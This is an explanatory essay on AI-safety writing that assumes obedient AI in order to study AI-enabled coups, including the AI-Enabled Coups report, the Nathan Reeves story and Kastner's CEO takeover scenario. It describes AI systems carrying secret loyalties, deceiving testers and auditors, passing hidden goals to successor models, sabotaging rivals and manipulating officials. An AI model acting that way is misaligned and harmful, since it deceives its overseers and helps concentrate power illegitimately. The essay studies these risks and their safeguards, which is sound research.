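# Assuming obedient AI in order to study coups and other dangers that would remain if alignment were solved

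## What it means to assume that AI obeys

AI alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intended. A system with other goals is misaligned, and the outcome that worries researchers most is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves against human wishes. Since 2024, a group of writers has instead assumed that advanced AI does what the people controlling it want, and asked what could still go wrong. A president or the head of an AI company might use obedient AI to seize a country, which is a human takeover. Decades of technological change might arrive within a few years and bring more decisions than governments can make well. People might also gradually lose their influence even though every AI system followed its instructions.

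This work assumes that AI does what people want. This obedience assumption is rather hard to define precisely, partly because "what people want" depends on which people, and partly because writers have used "alignment" to mean several different things.

### Intent and values

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the narrowest of the common definitions of alignment in 2018. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on risks from AI, that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and misaligned if it is not. His usual example of misalignment is a system that wants many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

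The word "trying" makes the definition about motive, not competence. An assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them, when he actually prefers oranges, is still aligned under this definition because she was trying to do what he wanted. The same goes for a machine that fails to foresee a side effect. The definition also deliberately leaves out whether what the operator wants is worthwhile, since getting a machine to help someone and working out what deserves help seem to be separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other.

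Value alignment means that an AI system acts on good or widely shared values, so it may refuse its operator. Suppose a head of government has lost an election and orders an AI system to help overturn the result. He wants pretexts for discarding ballots, letters to frighten the officials who certify the count, and a plan for the police. A value-aligned system refuses, while an intent-aligned system helps him. The intent-aligned system may ask him questions or warn him that the plan will probably fail, but it gives the warning to serve his aims.

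If the developers built the system to decline such orders, then by declining it does what they meant it to do. It is aligned in the general sense, and the operator still goes without his letters. So "assume that the AI is aligned" and "assume that the AI obeys" are different premises, and a study of coups needs the one about obedience. With value-aligned AI everywhere, a would-be usurper would first have to retrain or replace the machines that refused him. (None of this makes value alignment the obviously safer target. A system that can refuse a wrongful order may also refuse a rightful correction, and if its developers gave it poor values there may be no way back.)

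The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment would not reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) enough, and might even increase it. The post recommends aligning AI with democratically determined values instead. It uses "misalignment" to describe AI that is intent-aligned but misaligned with society at large, while other writers might describe much the same danger as misuse or human takeover. Because of this difference in terms, two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether "solving alignment" would make the world safe.

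### Who ends up with the power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), studied human takeover on the scale of a single state, and argued that a very small group, or one person, could carry it out even in an established democracy. They have also set the two kinds of takeover next to each other, in three steps each:

| Step | AI takeover | Human takeover |
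|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans build superhuman AI | Humans build superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

AI systems carry out the seizure of power in both columns. Anything that makes AI better at planning, hacking or fighting therefore increases both dangers, whereas evidence about alignment bears on the middle row. Both entries in that row can be true at once, since a group may believe it controls an AI system that is waiting for its own chance to take power.

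The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on what it would take to solve alignment, distinguishes rogue AI from other dangerous AI by intention. He says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or acquiring resources without permission. Suppose a dictator puts an AI general in charge of his army and it conquers a neighbouring country as he intended. That AI has not gone rogue, though it would have if it then ignored his instructions or refused to hand back the army. A machine that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world is not rogue either, if it does what the cult intended. Carlsmith's definition depends on who intended the harm, regardless of how large the harm is.

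Carlsmith admits that intentions can be unclear. Developers write documents that set out how a model should behave, and such a document, taken literally, may imply that the model should lie in some situation its writers never considered. But he argues that the frightening cases are seldom unclear in this way. If the document, taken literally, implied that the model should start killing people, its writers would reject the implication as soon as they saw it.

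In Carlsmith's account, AI has not taken over if people hand it power voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, even if they later regret it. He prefers "loss of control" to "AI takeover" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort. But many AI systems with different aims could push humans aside without a common plan, while fighting and trading among themselves. "AI takeover" is still the more familiar term, and it can cover both cases.

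### Reasoning from an "if"

A writer who claims that a small group could seize power if researchers solve alignment is not predicting whether they will solve it, just as a surgeon who tells a patient how to live after an operation is not predicting that she will survive it. The claim could be true whether alignment is nearly certain or hopeless, but the odds of solving alignment affect how much the claim matters.

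A little arithmetic makes the point exact. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the conditional probability of the other, that is, its probability given that the first has happened:

P(no AI takeover and a dictator) = P(no AI takeover) × P(a dictator, given no AI takeover)

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published guesses for the last term. Its members give a 2% to 20% chance that the head of an AI company uses AI to become dictator, conditional on humanity avoiding AI takeover. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding takeover should then put the chance of both avoiding takeover and getting such a dictator at 1% to 10%. Someone who thinks the chance of avoiding takeover is 10% should say 0.2% to 2%. These two people can accept the same conditional estimate even though they disagree profoundly about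 alignment.

The condition "given no AI takeover" is broader than "given that researchers solve alignment", because humanity could also avoid a takeover by never building AI strong enough to attempt one. A guess made under the broader condition therefore cannot be applied to the narrower one without further argument.

### Three ways of handling misalignment

Some, but not all, writers on these other dangers explicitly treat solved alignment as an assumption. An AI Futures Project scenario in which a chief executive secretly makes his company's AI systems loyal to himself opens with a list of assumptions, including that developers solve alignment in time. The writers add that this "might very well be false". Because alignment is a premise here, a critic who thinks it unlikely has given a reason to care less about the scenario, but has not found a mistake in it.

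Other writers leave out misalignment because someone else is already studying it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers the "grand challenges" that very fast AI-driven progress would bring. It includes AI takeover among them but focuses mainly on others, because takeover is already widely discussed. Dividing the work this way doesn't commit anyone to a view on how likely misalignment is. The natural objection is that the neglected subjects may not deserve more attention.

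The most ambitious claim is that a conclusion holds whether or not AI is aligned. Such a claim needs a separate defence for each case, and one may be stronger than the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, MacAskill made such a claim about work on AI character, the traits that developers try to give a system. He expects most of the benefit to come where AI has the intended character. But he thinks the work could also improve outcomes where AI takes over, because the AI might still have some of that character, and because some of the goals a misaligned AI might pursue are worse than others.

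Both critics and defenders often treat these positions as one. In the comments under the forum copy of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader quoted the remark that takeover risk is "already well-discussed elsewhere" and objected that the remaining challenges never arise unless humans control superintelligent AI. The reader added that nobody has shown that aligning such a system is possible even in principle. This objection treats leaving takeover to other work as if it were assuming that takeover won't happen. It is partly fair, but it has to be judged separately for each challenge. A treaty on the resources of space presupposes governments that can still sign it, so anyone who recommends one has implicitly assumed that AI has not taken over. A new kind of weapon, by contrast, could arrive before any AI system is able to take over, and preparing for it presupposes much less.

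On the defenders' side the blurring goes back to the beginnings of this literature. An early landmark is Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), a list that Finnveden compiled and released in January of that year. Its full title adds "Other Than by Working on Alignment". The projects fall under four heads:

- governing a period in which technology might advance thirty times faster or more;
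- helping people reach correct beliefs, and resisting AI that persuades them of false ones;
- the sentience and rights of digital minds;
- backup plans for misaligned AI, together with research on making AI systems cooperate.

Finnveden says that most of the projects would be worth doing even if aligned AI were guaranteed, and that some would be especially valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable. The title simply leaves alignment to others. These positions are consistent because different projects rest on different assumptions. The backup plans are for worlds where alignment has failed. One of Finnveden's favourite projects, studying how AI personalities form and generalise, fits both halves of the last category because it might make a misaligned system less vicious and might also help AI systems and the people they assist bargain without ruinous conflict. But a reader who remembers only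 the title could easily think Finnveden expects alignment to turn out fine, and a defender pressed on that assumption can always avoid defending it by saying that alignment was someone else's subject.

Later that year, other essays put the question more bluntly. Seth Herd, for example, asked whether humanity would die anyway if it solved alignment. Carlsmith addressed the more basic question of what would count as solving it, first in rough notes from 2024 titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* and then in a more polished essay that revises and shortens part of them.

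### How much "solved" covers

Carlsmith defines the alignment problem as solved when humans have not lost control to rogue AI, have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do the useful work they are capable of. Superintelligent AI is AI vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. Building no superintelligent agents counts as "avoiding" the problem. Building them but being able to use them safely only for, say, mathematics, or only under very tight restrictions, counts as "handling" it.

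The benefits condition requires only access to the benefits. Carlsmith notes that it is met even if a totalitarian regime uses its superintelligent AI mainly for bad ends. His definition of success is therefore compatible with a human takeover, and assuming success in his sense does not specify who gives the AI its orders.

Carlsmith also lists five stricter standards that his definition does not include. "Safety at all scales" would mean being able to safely develop AI up to the most powerful possible. "Fully competitive safety" would mean doing so while keeping pace with the most reckless rivals, so that caution puts developers at almost no disadvantage. "Near-term safety" rules out a loss of control for the first few decades or so, and "permanent safety" rules it out forever. "Complete alignment" requires AI systems that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.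 He thinks humans should not try to settle all this in advance, and that safe superintelligent help would put them in a better position to tackle it later.

Without those additions, solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense does not rule out an AI takeover, even within the year. One company might have solved it while a rogue system is already loose elsewhere, or while less careful rivals hold most of the power.

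How much obedience an argument must assume depends on its subject. An argument about a coup need only assume that one leader's set of AI systems stays obedient until the capital has fallen and for some time afterwards. An argument about what governments should do over the following thirty years must assume something close to near-term safety for everyone's AI, including that of careless developers. A writer who establishes only the first assumption but relies on the second still needs to justify a much larger assumption.

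Complete alignment is the strongest premise on the list, but it leaves open whose values the AI shares. AI that fully shared the considered values of the whole population would presumably refuse to help with a coup, so an analyst who assumed it would rule out the coup they wanted to study. If the AI instead fully shared one dictator's considered values, it might serve him better than any army has served a ruler.

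## How obedient AI could make a coup possible

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force for him, officials to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the country running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take this premise from political science in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They argue that advanced AI could replace the people who might refuse, and so remove a check that has limited rulers throughout history.

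### Soldiers, officials and machines

The check works in several ways. Soldiers often decline to join coups. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Ordinary people can also make a country ungovernable. In a 2025 discussion of the report on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed.

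But plotters don't need to win over most of the army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince each soldier that all the others have already accepted the new regime. They capture a radio station and announce that they have won, and if nobody contradicts them, soldiers go along and the coup succeeds. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

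In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson describes a "phase shift" when AI can do the whole of a soldier's or an official's job. While AI only helps officials work faster, a leader still needs them. Once AI can replace them, he can dismiss anyone who objects, and strikes lose their force because machines can do the strikers' work. He can even discard the allies who helped him into power.

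A plotter wouldn't need every machine on his side either. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that it might be enough if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. An AI system that refuses to join a coup but does nothing to stop it would be part of that 90%, so refusal alone may not save the government.

### The size of the workforce

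The authors consider AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, together with robots that can do a soldier's work. No such AI existed in 2025, but they thought its arrival within five or ten years was plausible enough to justify studying the consequences.

Their estimate of how much AI labour one company could command in 2030 is a simple division. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has projections that imply about 10²³ operations per second for the largest AI company by then. Estimates of the human brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do a brain's work, the company could run between

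10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies

and

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

A figure of 1 to 10 billion therefore requires a brain estimate near the bottom of the range, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. The authors find the high numbers more plausible because they think recent progress in AI favours the lower brain estimates, and they expect automated research to make AI more efficient still. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 hours an average American works, so the workforce would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. The equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers do research and development worldwide.

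All of these numbers hold only if the company uses all its chips to run copies at human speed. It could instead run faster copies, but fewer of them. A large workforce helps a plotter only if he commands it, and most of the copies would presumably be working for customers rather than for the head of the company.

### Singular loyalty

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI could make a coup more likely. The simplest is singular loyalty, where leaders openly demand AI that obeys them over the law and institutions. In one of the paper's short scenarios, a military buys robots to replace its soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the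 robots will obey his illegal orders in some situations.

This kind of coup would not require a brilliant plan. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president could carry it out openly, because drones have never been expected to check whether orders are lawful. A president who pushed for loyal robots would meet opposition, but he could fire some opponents and intimidate others. Once he had the robots, he would probably use as little force as possible. He could ignore one court ruling after another and send the robots to clear the streets when people protested.

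For a coup to work this way, the robots have to obey a kind of order that they probably never met in training. According to the paper, a military is unlikely to train its AI to take part in coups and more likely to leave coups out of the training altogether. A leader planning a coup therefore couldn't be sure that the robots' obedience would extend to one. If it didn't, they might halt or report him, and he would have exposed himself as a traitor, so he needs good reason to expect obedience before he gives the order.

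However, AI needn't be completely obedient to make a coup possible. Davidson thinks a robot army that answers only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, because its framers never imagined one. Where the law is that unclear, AI that never knowingly breaks it might still help a president escape legal limits. Similarly, in the report's scenario about an AI company, managers train an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, and the system follows even those that are plainly wrong, including some that prepare for a later coup.

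### Secret loyalty

The authors think company leaders are the people most likely to use secret loyalty, where AI appears to serve an institution but covertly serves someone else, because the head of a company can't claim to be commander-in-chief. They compare such a system to a human spy. They argue that once AI does most of the work of developing new AI, secretly loyal systems could pass their loyalty on to the next generation, and eventually to systems that run weapons.

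The evidence that this is possible comes from "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a cue appears. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that he regards them as a basic proof of concept and isn't worried about them in their current form. A secretly loyal system would have to judge for itself when to act, as a spy does, and almost never give itself away by accident. The authors wrote in 2025 that putting such a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

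Secret loyalty requires far more of an AI than open loyalty does. The AI has to deceive its users, its testers and the military while staying honest with one person, and each generation has to pass exactly that arrangement on to the next. But an AI that can do this could also deceive the person it is supposed to serve. The authors acknowledge that secret loyalty resembles what alignment researchers call scheming or deceptive misalignment, in which an AI might learn by accident to hide its real aims. The difference is that with secret loyalty, somebody builds in the deception on purpose.

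Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, hoped that this resemblance would deter plotters. He argued that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, and that if he is 95% sure his secretly loyal AI is really loyal to him, starting a coup means accepting a 5% chance of causing an AI takeover. Davidson replied that an AI system may be able to deceive its makers without being inclined to, and that the company might have good evidence that it isn't. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before accidental scheming does, because a large, deliberate research effort can achieve far more than one system working alone. Davidson added that a company that has decided to release a powerful system has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned, and he saw no reason why training it to be loyal to the chief executive should make that risk much worse.

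Filan pointed out that the plotter would also have to spread his AI further and faster than he otherwise would, since he couldn't count on winning if half the army ran on a rival's systems. Davidson hadn't thought of this and agreed that it gave some hope. A company too worried about misalignment to put its AI into the military would also be too worried to do so for a coup. But Davidson expects companies to release their systems widely because they won't be worried enough. If he is right, Filan's deterrent would mainly restrain people who already take misalignment seriously.

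A military uses hundreds of different systems, and Davidson doubts that anyone could predict whether a hidden loyalty would carry over to all of them. Contractors and military security staff would be looking for flaws, and an auditor with better methods might discover the loyalty years later. He calls the technical hurdle much higher for someone planting such a loyalty than for a president, who can claim to be acting legitimately at every step.

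### Exclusive access

Both kinds of loyalty matter most once the government or the army has adopted the AI. Exclusive access, in which a few people have far stronger AI capabilities than everyone else, could be dangerous even without such adoption. The authors expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and governments may merge the remaining ones into a single national project. Automated research could widen the gap further. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring about three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would resemble the gap between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and ChatGPT.

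Access could also narrow inside the leading project. AI companies keep internal versions of their models that lack the usual refusals. Many employees need these models for their work today, but a company that has automated its research could limit access to a few executives, who might ask the models for help with strategy, lobbying, hacking or weapons.

Here the AI doesn't need to be loyal to anyone. It is enough that the AI helps whoever gives it instructions, as long as only a few people can instruct it. This is plain intent alignment, and it is easier to imagine than an AI acting as a spy. But if the AI is much better at strategy than any human, the user has to trust advice he can't check, because he can't easily distinguish a plan that serves him from one that only seems to.

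Davidson told AXRP that it is much less clear whether exclusive access could produce a coup by itself. A head of state would most obviously use it to work out how to get loyal AI into the army. Without loyal AI there, a plotter might have to build his own army in secret, which relies on stronger claims about what superintelligent AI could do with a few factories. The report describes two other routes. A plotter with a large enough advantage in hacking might seize or disable robots that the army already uses, almost regardless of the goals their developers gave them. Or a president without robots might use AI to win elections, watch his opponents and prosecute them selectively, until nobody could stop him from dissolving the legislature.

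### The case of Nathan Reeves

The authors combine all three dangers in a story set in 2030. The US government merges advanced AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives Dr Nathan Reeves broad authority over it. Reeves has no plan for a coup at first, but he comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser offers him a solution. The table goes through the story and marks each point that depends on the AI being obedient.

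| Event | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI that answers only to him | Follow his instructions and report him to nobody |
| An AI adviser that only he can use proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him | Give advice that serves his aims |
| He orders his AI workforce to do this, and outside testers find nothing | Pass on loyalty to Reeves in particular, generation after generation |
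| The military adopts drones, tanks and communication networks built this way | Obey ordinary commanders until he says otherwise |
| The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves has robots surround the White House | Obey him against the chain of command, at the first attempt |
| Reeves declares himself head of state | Go on obeying him |

At the beginning of the story, Reeves needs only a capable and discreet research staff, but by the end he needs thousands of machines to obey him instead of the president, and he can't rehearse this without giving himself away.

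The adviser's proposal is excellent advice if the adviser wants what Reeves wants. But a misaligned adviser that hoped to control the army might well propose the same plan, since it would put the adviser's own successors in charge of every tank. Reeves cannot tell which kind of adviser he has, and he has already replaced the people who could have checked.

### If the AI only pretends to obey

The AI Futures Project assumes that developers solve alignment, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not. In *AI-Enabled Coups* they write that their analysis "does not depend on strong assumptions" about AI alignment, the number of leading AI projects or the state's political system. They write that the risk exists whether or not humans can align AI. If humans can, someone could align it to one person or a few people. If humans fail without noticing, someone might attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned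 AI, which "might well temporarily succeed" until the AI seized power itself. They think a coup would become less likely only if the AI was obviously misaligned.

Filan also suggested to Davidson that, in the simplest story about a president and his robots, alignment itself is the technology that makes the coup possible. Davidson answered that a president might mistakenly believe his army was loyal, stage the coup and take power, and so lay the groundwork for an AI takeover. Better alignment research would determine who kept power afterwards. Davidson conceded that a president would be unwise to rely on AI if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, so visibly solving it would make the coup more likely.

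The Reeves story is a good test of this reply. Suppose his AI is misaligned from the start, but patient and very good at hiding it. The early steps barely change. The AI does excellent research because it wants to keep his trust, and it may offer the same advice. When it has to build successors loyal to Reeves, it could instead build ones that share its own aims and pretend to be loyal to him. Outside testers would find nothing in either case, and Reeves would see what he expected to see. When he gives the order, the robots surround the White House because this gives them control of the capital. He becomes head of state, but only for as long as the machines have a use for him.

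The coup could therefore still succeed with a misaligned AI, but only if the AI were competent, patient, able to fool its makers and expecting to gain from the coup. If it behaved erratically, some of the robots might stay in their hangars and the plot would probably collapse. If it had aims of its own but saw Reeves as an obstacle, it might betray him to the president in return for something it wanted. The claim that coups are a risk "whether or not" humans can align AI is true in the sense that a coup is plausible in both cases. But it isn't equally likely to succeed in both, and the paper gives no estimate of how much the risk would change.

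On the day of the coup, the result is still a human takeover, since Reeves has seized the country with the help of AI. But under Carlsmith's definition the AI had already gone rogue, because it was misrepresenting its motives all along. The coup is therefore also a stage in an AI takeover. Preventing it doesn't require choosing between these descriptions, because a government that keeps Reeves from commanding the army also keeps his machines from using him to gain control of it.

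The distinction matters much more for how bad the coup would be. The authors give several reasons to fear coups of this kind more than ordinary ones. The ruler could do without human allies entirely. If his country led the world in AI, he might come to dominate other countries. He could also stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems that preserved and pursued his goals far into the future. The last reason depends on Carlsmith's near-term safety or even permanent safety, since a deceptively misaligned army might keep Reeves in power for only a few months or years.

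Davidson told the AXRP podcast that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the risk of AI takeover at about the same. He called the coup figure "very made up" and reached it by imagining a couple of uncertain steps with a 40% chance each. He then wondered whether it should be higher, since a coup could come through either a president or a company. The two estimates probably overlap, because some coups might use AI that later takes over, and adding them would count those cases twice.

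### Safeguards that need AI to refuse

The paper proposes three groups of safeguards: rules about how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and arrangements that keep any one person from controlling too much AI.

Many of the rules would apply to the AI itself. Developers should train it to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or put secret loyalties into other systems. The authors want military AI to judge orders for itself and sometimes refuse one even when a military leader insists it is legal. This would be a change from 2025, when military AI only followed instructions and left legal responsibility to human operators. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

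An AI that followed these rules would not be purely obedient, because it would put law and constitutional order ahead of the person giving the orders. So although the analysis is about a world of intent-aligned AI, it recommends a limited form of value alignment.

To enforce the rules, companies would test whether their models refuse prohibited requests and log how people use the models. Independent auditors would check the models for hidden aims. The authors cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who asked several teams to find a model's hidden objective. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams that could see its training data succeeded. The authors conclude that auditors need deep access to a model and to the records of how developers made it. They also want security measures that hold against a company's own chief executive, and no internal models that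 will do anything the executive asks. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that someone with a good reason to use AI for dangerous biology, for example, should get a system that helps with that subject but keeps its other restrictions.

The remaining measures spread control among people:

- different officers command different groups of robots, or large operations need the approval of several people;
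- the military buys AI from several independent projects, so that one compromised supplier can't deliver the whole army;
- robots have a remote off-switch that works whatever the AI has learned;
- legislators, auditors and employees get access to powerful AI too, except where wide access would itself be dangerous;
- governments avoid merging all AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary.

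The last of these may conflict with efforts to prevent misalignment. A single project could reduce racing between companies and keep its models more secure, but it would also give somebody like Reeves an opportunity for a coup. Davidson told AXRP that this is the main conflict between the two concerns, and that most other measures help with both. He would prefer several well-regulated projects, but he thinks the present arrangements are so poor that a carefully designed single project might still improve on them.

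The authors admit that a leader could try to dismantle the safeguards, but they reply that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. They also think that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so an obstacle that a determined plotter could overcome might still prevent most attempts. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, even powerful people have a reason to support protection against one.

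Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that preventing misalignment requires solving hard technical problems in a way that preventing coups doesn't. That seems right for divided command, which would limit a misaligned AI as well as a loyal one. It is less convincing for safeguards that rely on AI refusing to help with a coup. A usurper needs AI to obey him for perhaps a few days, but a country that relies on refusal needs its AI to judge correctly for as long as it serves, even when a president offers it clever legal arguments. A deceptively misaligned system would pass the tests and then help whichever side suited it. Anyone who expects alignment to be hard should therefore trust off-switches and rival suppliers more than refusal. Davidson described one such arrangement to AXRP, in which one company's AI controls a robot and another company's AI can shut it down.

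In the same Future of Life Institute interview, he went further than refusal and proposed that developers could build AI to maintain a balance of power. People would gradually hand over more work to systems that follow the law and their organisation's rules, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people at once. By the time progress became very fast, these systems would already be providing the check on leaders that human soldiers and officials provide today. This would place enormous trust in the AI, since it would be watching everyone else.

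Filan told Davidson he worried that such a system might enforce the law too well. The United States exists because some British colonies broke the law, he said, and AI that always enforced the law might have prevented that. The law can also be unclear. Davidson agreed that this was a serious question and said he hadn't thought much about it. If California tried to secede with wide public support but no legal right, the builders of an automated army would already have determined how it responded, perhaps without realizing it. Davidson suggested that AI might predict how the judges of the Supreme Court would rule if they were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition matters because an army that simply obeyed the judges would let them stage a coup.

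*AI-Enabled Coups* describes much the same difficulty in its appendix. AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, which would give the writers too much power. It could defer to a committee, which might then seize control itself. Or it could interpret the text on its own and fall for a loophole. The paper doesn't choose between these options. Its firmest advice is to spend a great deal of effort and computing power looking for cases where the rules fail, including absurd and controversial ones, before anyone arms the systems.

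## A takeover scenario that lists its assumptions

Nathan Reeves needs robots around the White House to take power, but the chief executive in Alex Kastner's story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gains even more power without any open use of force. The AI Futures Project published the story in October 2025. It draws heavily on the work of Davidson and his co-authors, and takes its fictional company, OpenBrain, and its pace of events from *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 forecast in the form of a story.

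Before the story begins, Kastner states four assumptions:

- (A) Researchers solve alignment in time, so the most advanced AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend.
- (B) Finding out what goals an AI system has remains harder than giving it goals, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country lead everyone else by a wide margin.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes it when he gets the chance.

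Kastner leaves readers to decide how dubious the last assumption is. The worry behind it is at least as old as OpenAI. In an email from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid a dictatorship built on AI. He warned against giving the organisation a structure that would let the recipient become a dictator.

### What each turn of the plot needs

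In July 2027, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human, and its chief executive expects the government to step in soon. He wants to cure cancer and perhaps death, but he also likes being in control. He considers making the company's AI secretly loyal to himself. He lacks the technical skill and wouldn't dare ask an engineer, but he has private access to a version of Agent-3, the company's current AI, that never refuses a request. In August he orders it to do the work.

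So far the plot needs an ambitious man and an obedient AI. It also needs (A), though in an unusual form. Agent-4 appears to follow the company's written rules but actually serves the chief executive. To OpenBrain's alignment researchers, (A) has failed, because they meant Agent-4 to have other goals. The plot needs training to work for whoever secretly controls it, even if the AI doesn't end up with the goals that the company as a whole intended.

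The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the chief executive loses his special access. This would end most conspiracies, but Agent-4 is already designing its successor, Agent-5, and passes the loyalty on to it. (A) now has to hold without human help, because Agent-4 must give Agent-5 exactly the right goal. (B) has to hold as well, because the company's alignment team is still looking for problems. A few committee members think about seizing power themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

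Early in 2028, the committee and Agent-5 persuade the President to merge OpenBrain's American rivals into a single project. The heads of the rival companies distrust the chief executive, and the government lets the rivals' AI systems audit Agent-5, but they find nothing. (B) explains this only when combined with the assumption of a wide lead, because the rivals are three to six months behind and their systems are much weaker than Agent-5. If the rivals were nearly level, their AI might find the loyalty.

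Officials also ignore the rivals' suspicions because they can't imagine giving up their best AI during a tight race with China. The scenario therefore assumes that OpenBrain is too far ahead for anyone to check its AI, while China seems too close for officials to risk giving that AI up. Both can be true if officials misjudge the race, but if OpenBrain's lead were obvious to everyone, they would have no excuse for ignoring the suspicions.

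Kastner says that one group would find it harder to act against government and society if several teams stay close together. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project observed that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead. Its scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) ​puts two rivals only one month behind OpenBrain.

In the rest of Kastner's story, Agent-5 spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It writes speeches and gives advice to almost everyone with ambition, but it serves the chief executive better and occasionally sabotages his rivals. It also tilts social media slightly in his favour. A politician close to the chief executive wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive then gradually replaces the President's other advisers with his own people. Kastner compares him to a shogun ruling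 behind a powerless emperor. Chinese diplomats settle the real decisions with him before the President holds a ceremonial meeting with China's leader. Eventually he controls the future, at least in America's share of space.

### Whether persuasion could go that far

The four assumptions leave out the step from admired businessman to ruler. Readers of the scenario questioned that step, which depends on how much superhuman political skill can achieve. One reader doubted that quietly sabotaging opponents and biasing the media could raise the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than about tenfold. If his odds without secretly loyal AI were one to a thousand, for example, they would rise only to one to a hundred. The same reader compared Agent-5 to TikTok, which had probably never been able to put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, and expected the losers of any large shift in power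 to notice that something was wrong.

Kastner replied that Agent-5 could tailor its influence to each person and coordinate it across the whole internet. The chief executive also starts with power and prestige, and he can take credit for the benefits that Agent-5 brings. Another reader pointed out that in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027. The first reader had assumed a much weaker system, and conceded that the manipulation would be more likely than not to work if Agent-5 had those skills. So their disagreement was mostly about how good AI would become at politics, and how soon.

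Someone else in the discussion raised an objection that doesn't depend on that. They wrote that researchers have studied how to nudge large groups of people, but that there seems to be no evidence that AI could get particular individuals to do particular things. The chief executive needs that ability to remove the President's advisers one by one.

Even if these readers are right, the chief executive could still stage a coup using flaws that Agent-5 hid in the military's autonomous weapons, though in the story he never does. Kastner's earlier draft ended in a military coup, but he dropped that ending because he thought an AI that could defeat the human military with robots could probably also find a less heavy-handed method. Doubts about persuasion are therefore a stronger objection to the quiet ending than to the danger as a whole.

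### Intended goals that nobody can check

Kastner acknowledges that assumptions (A) and (B) don't fit together easily. If nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, it's unclear how its developers could make sure it has the ones they intended. But he thinks holding both assumptions is fairly common, particularly at the leading AI companies. Safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about (A).

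One way to reconcile them is to suppose that AI systems have the intended goals, as (A) assumes, but only by luck, and that nobody can confirm it. The story would then unfold as Kastner tells it, but the chief executive would be gambling, since he would have no good reason to think that Agent-4 was loyal to him.

Another way is to rely on the training method instead of inspecting each system. Researchers might check the goals of weaker systems, learn which training methods work, and use those methods on systems too advanced to check. This would give them some evidence for (A) while (B) remained true of the newest systems. But the chief executive would need the method to work on a more capable system than any the researchers had checked, and for a goal they had never tried to instil.

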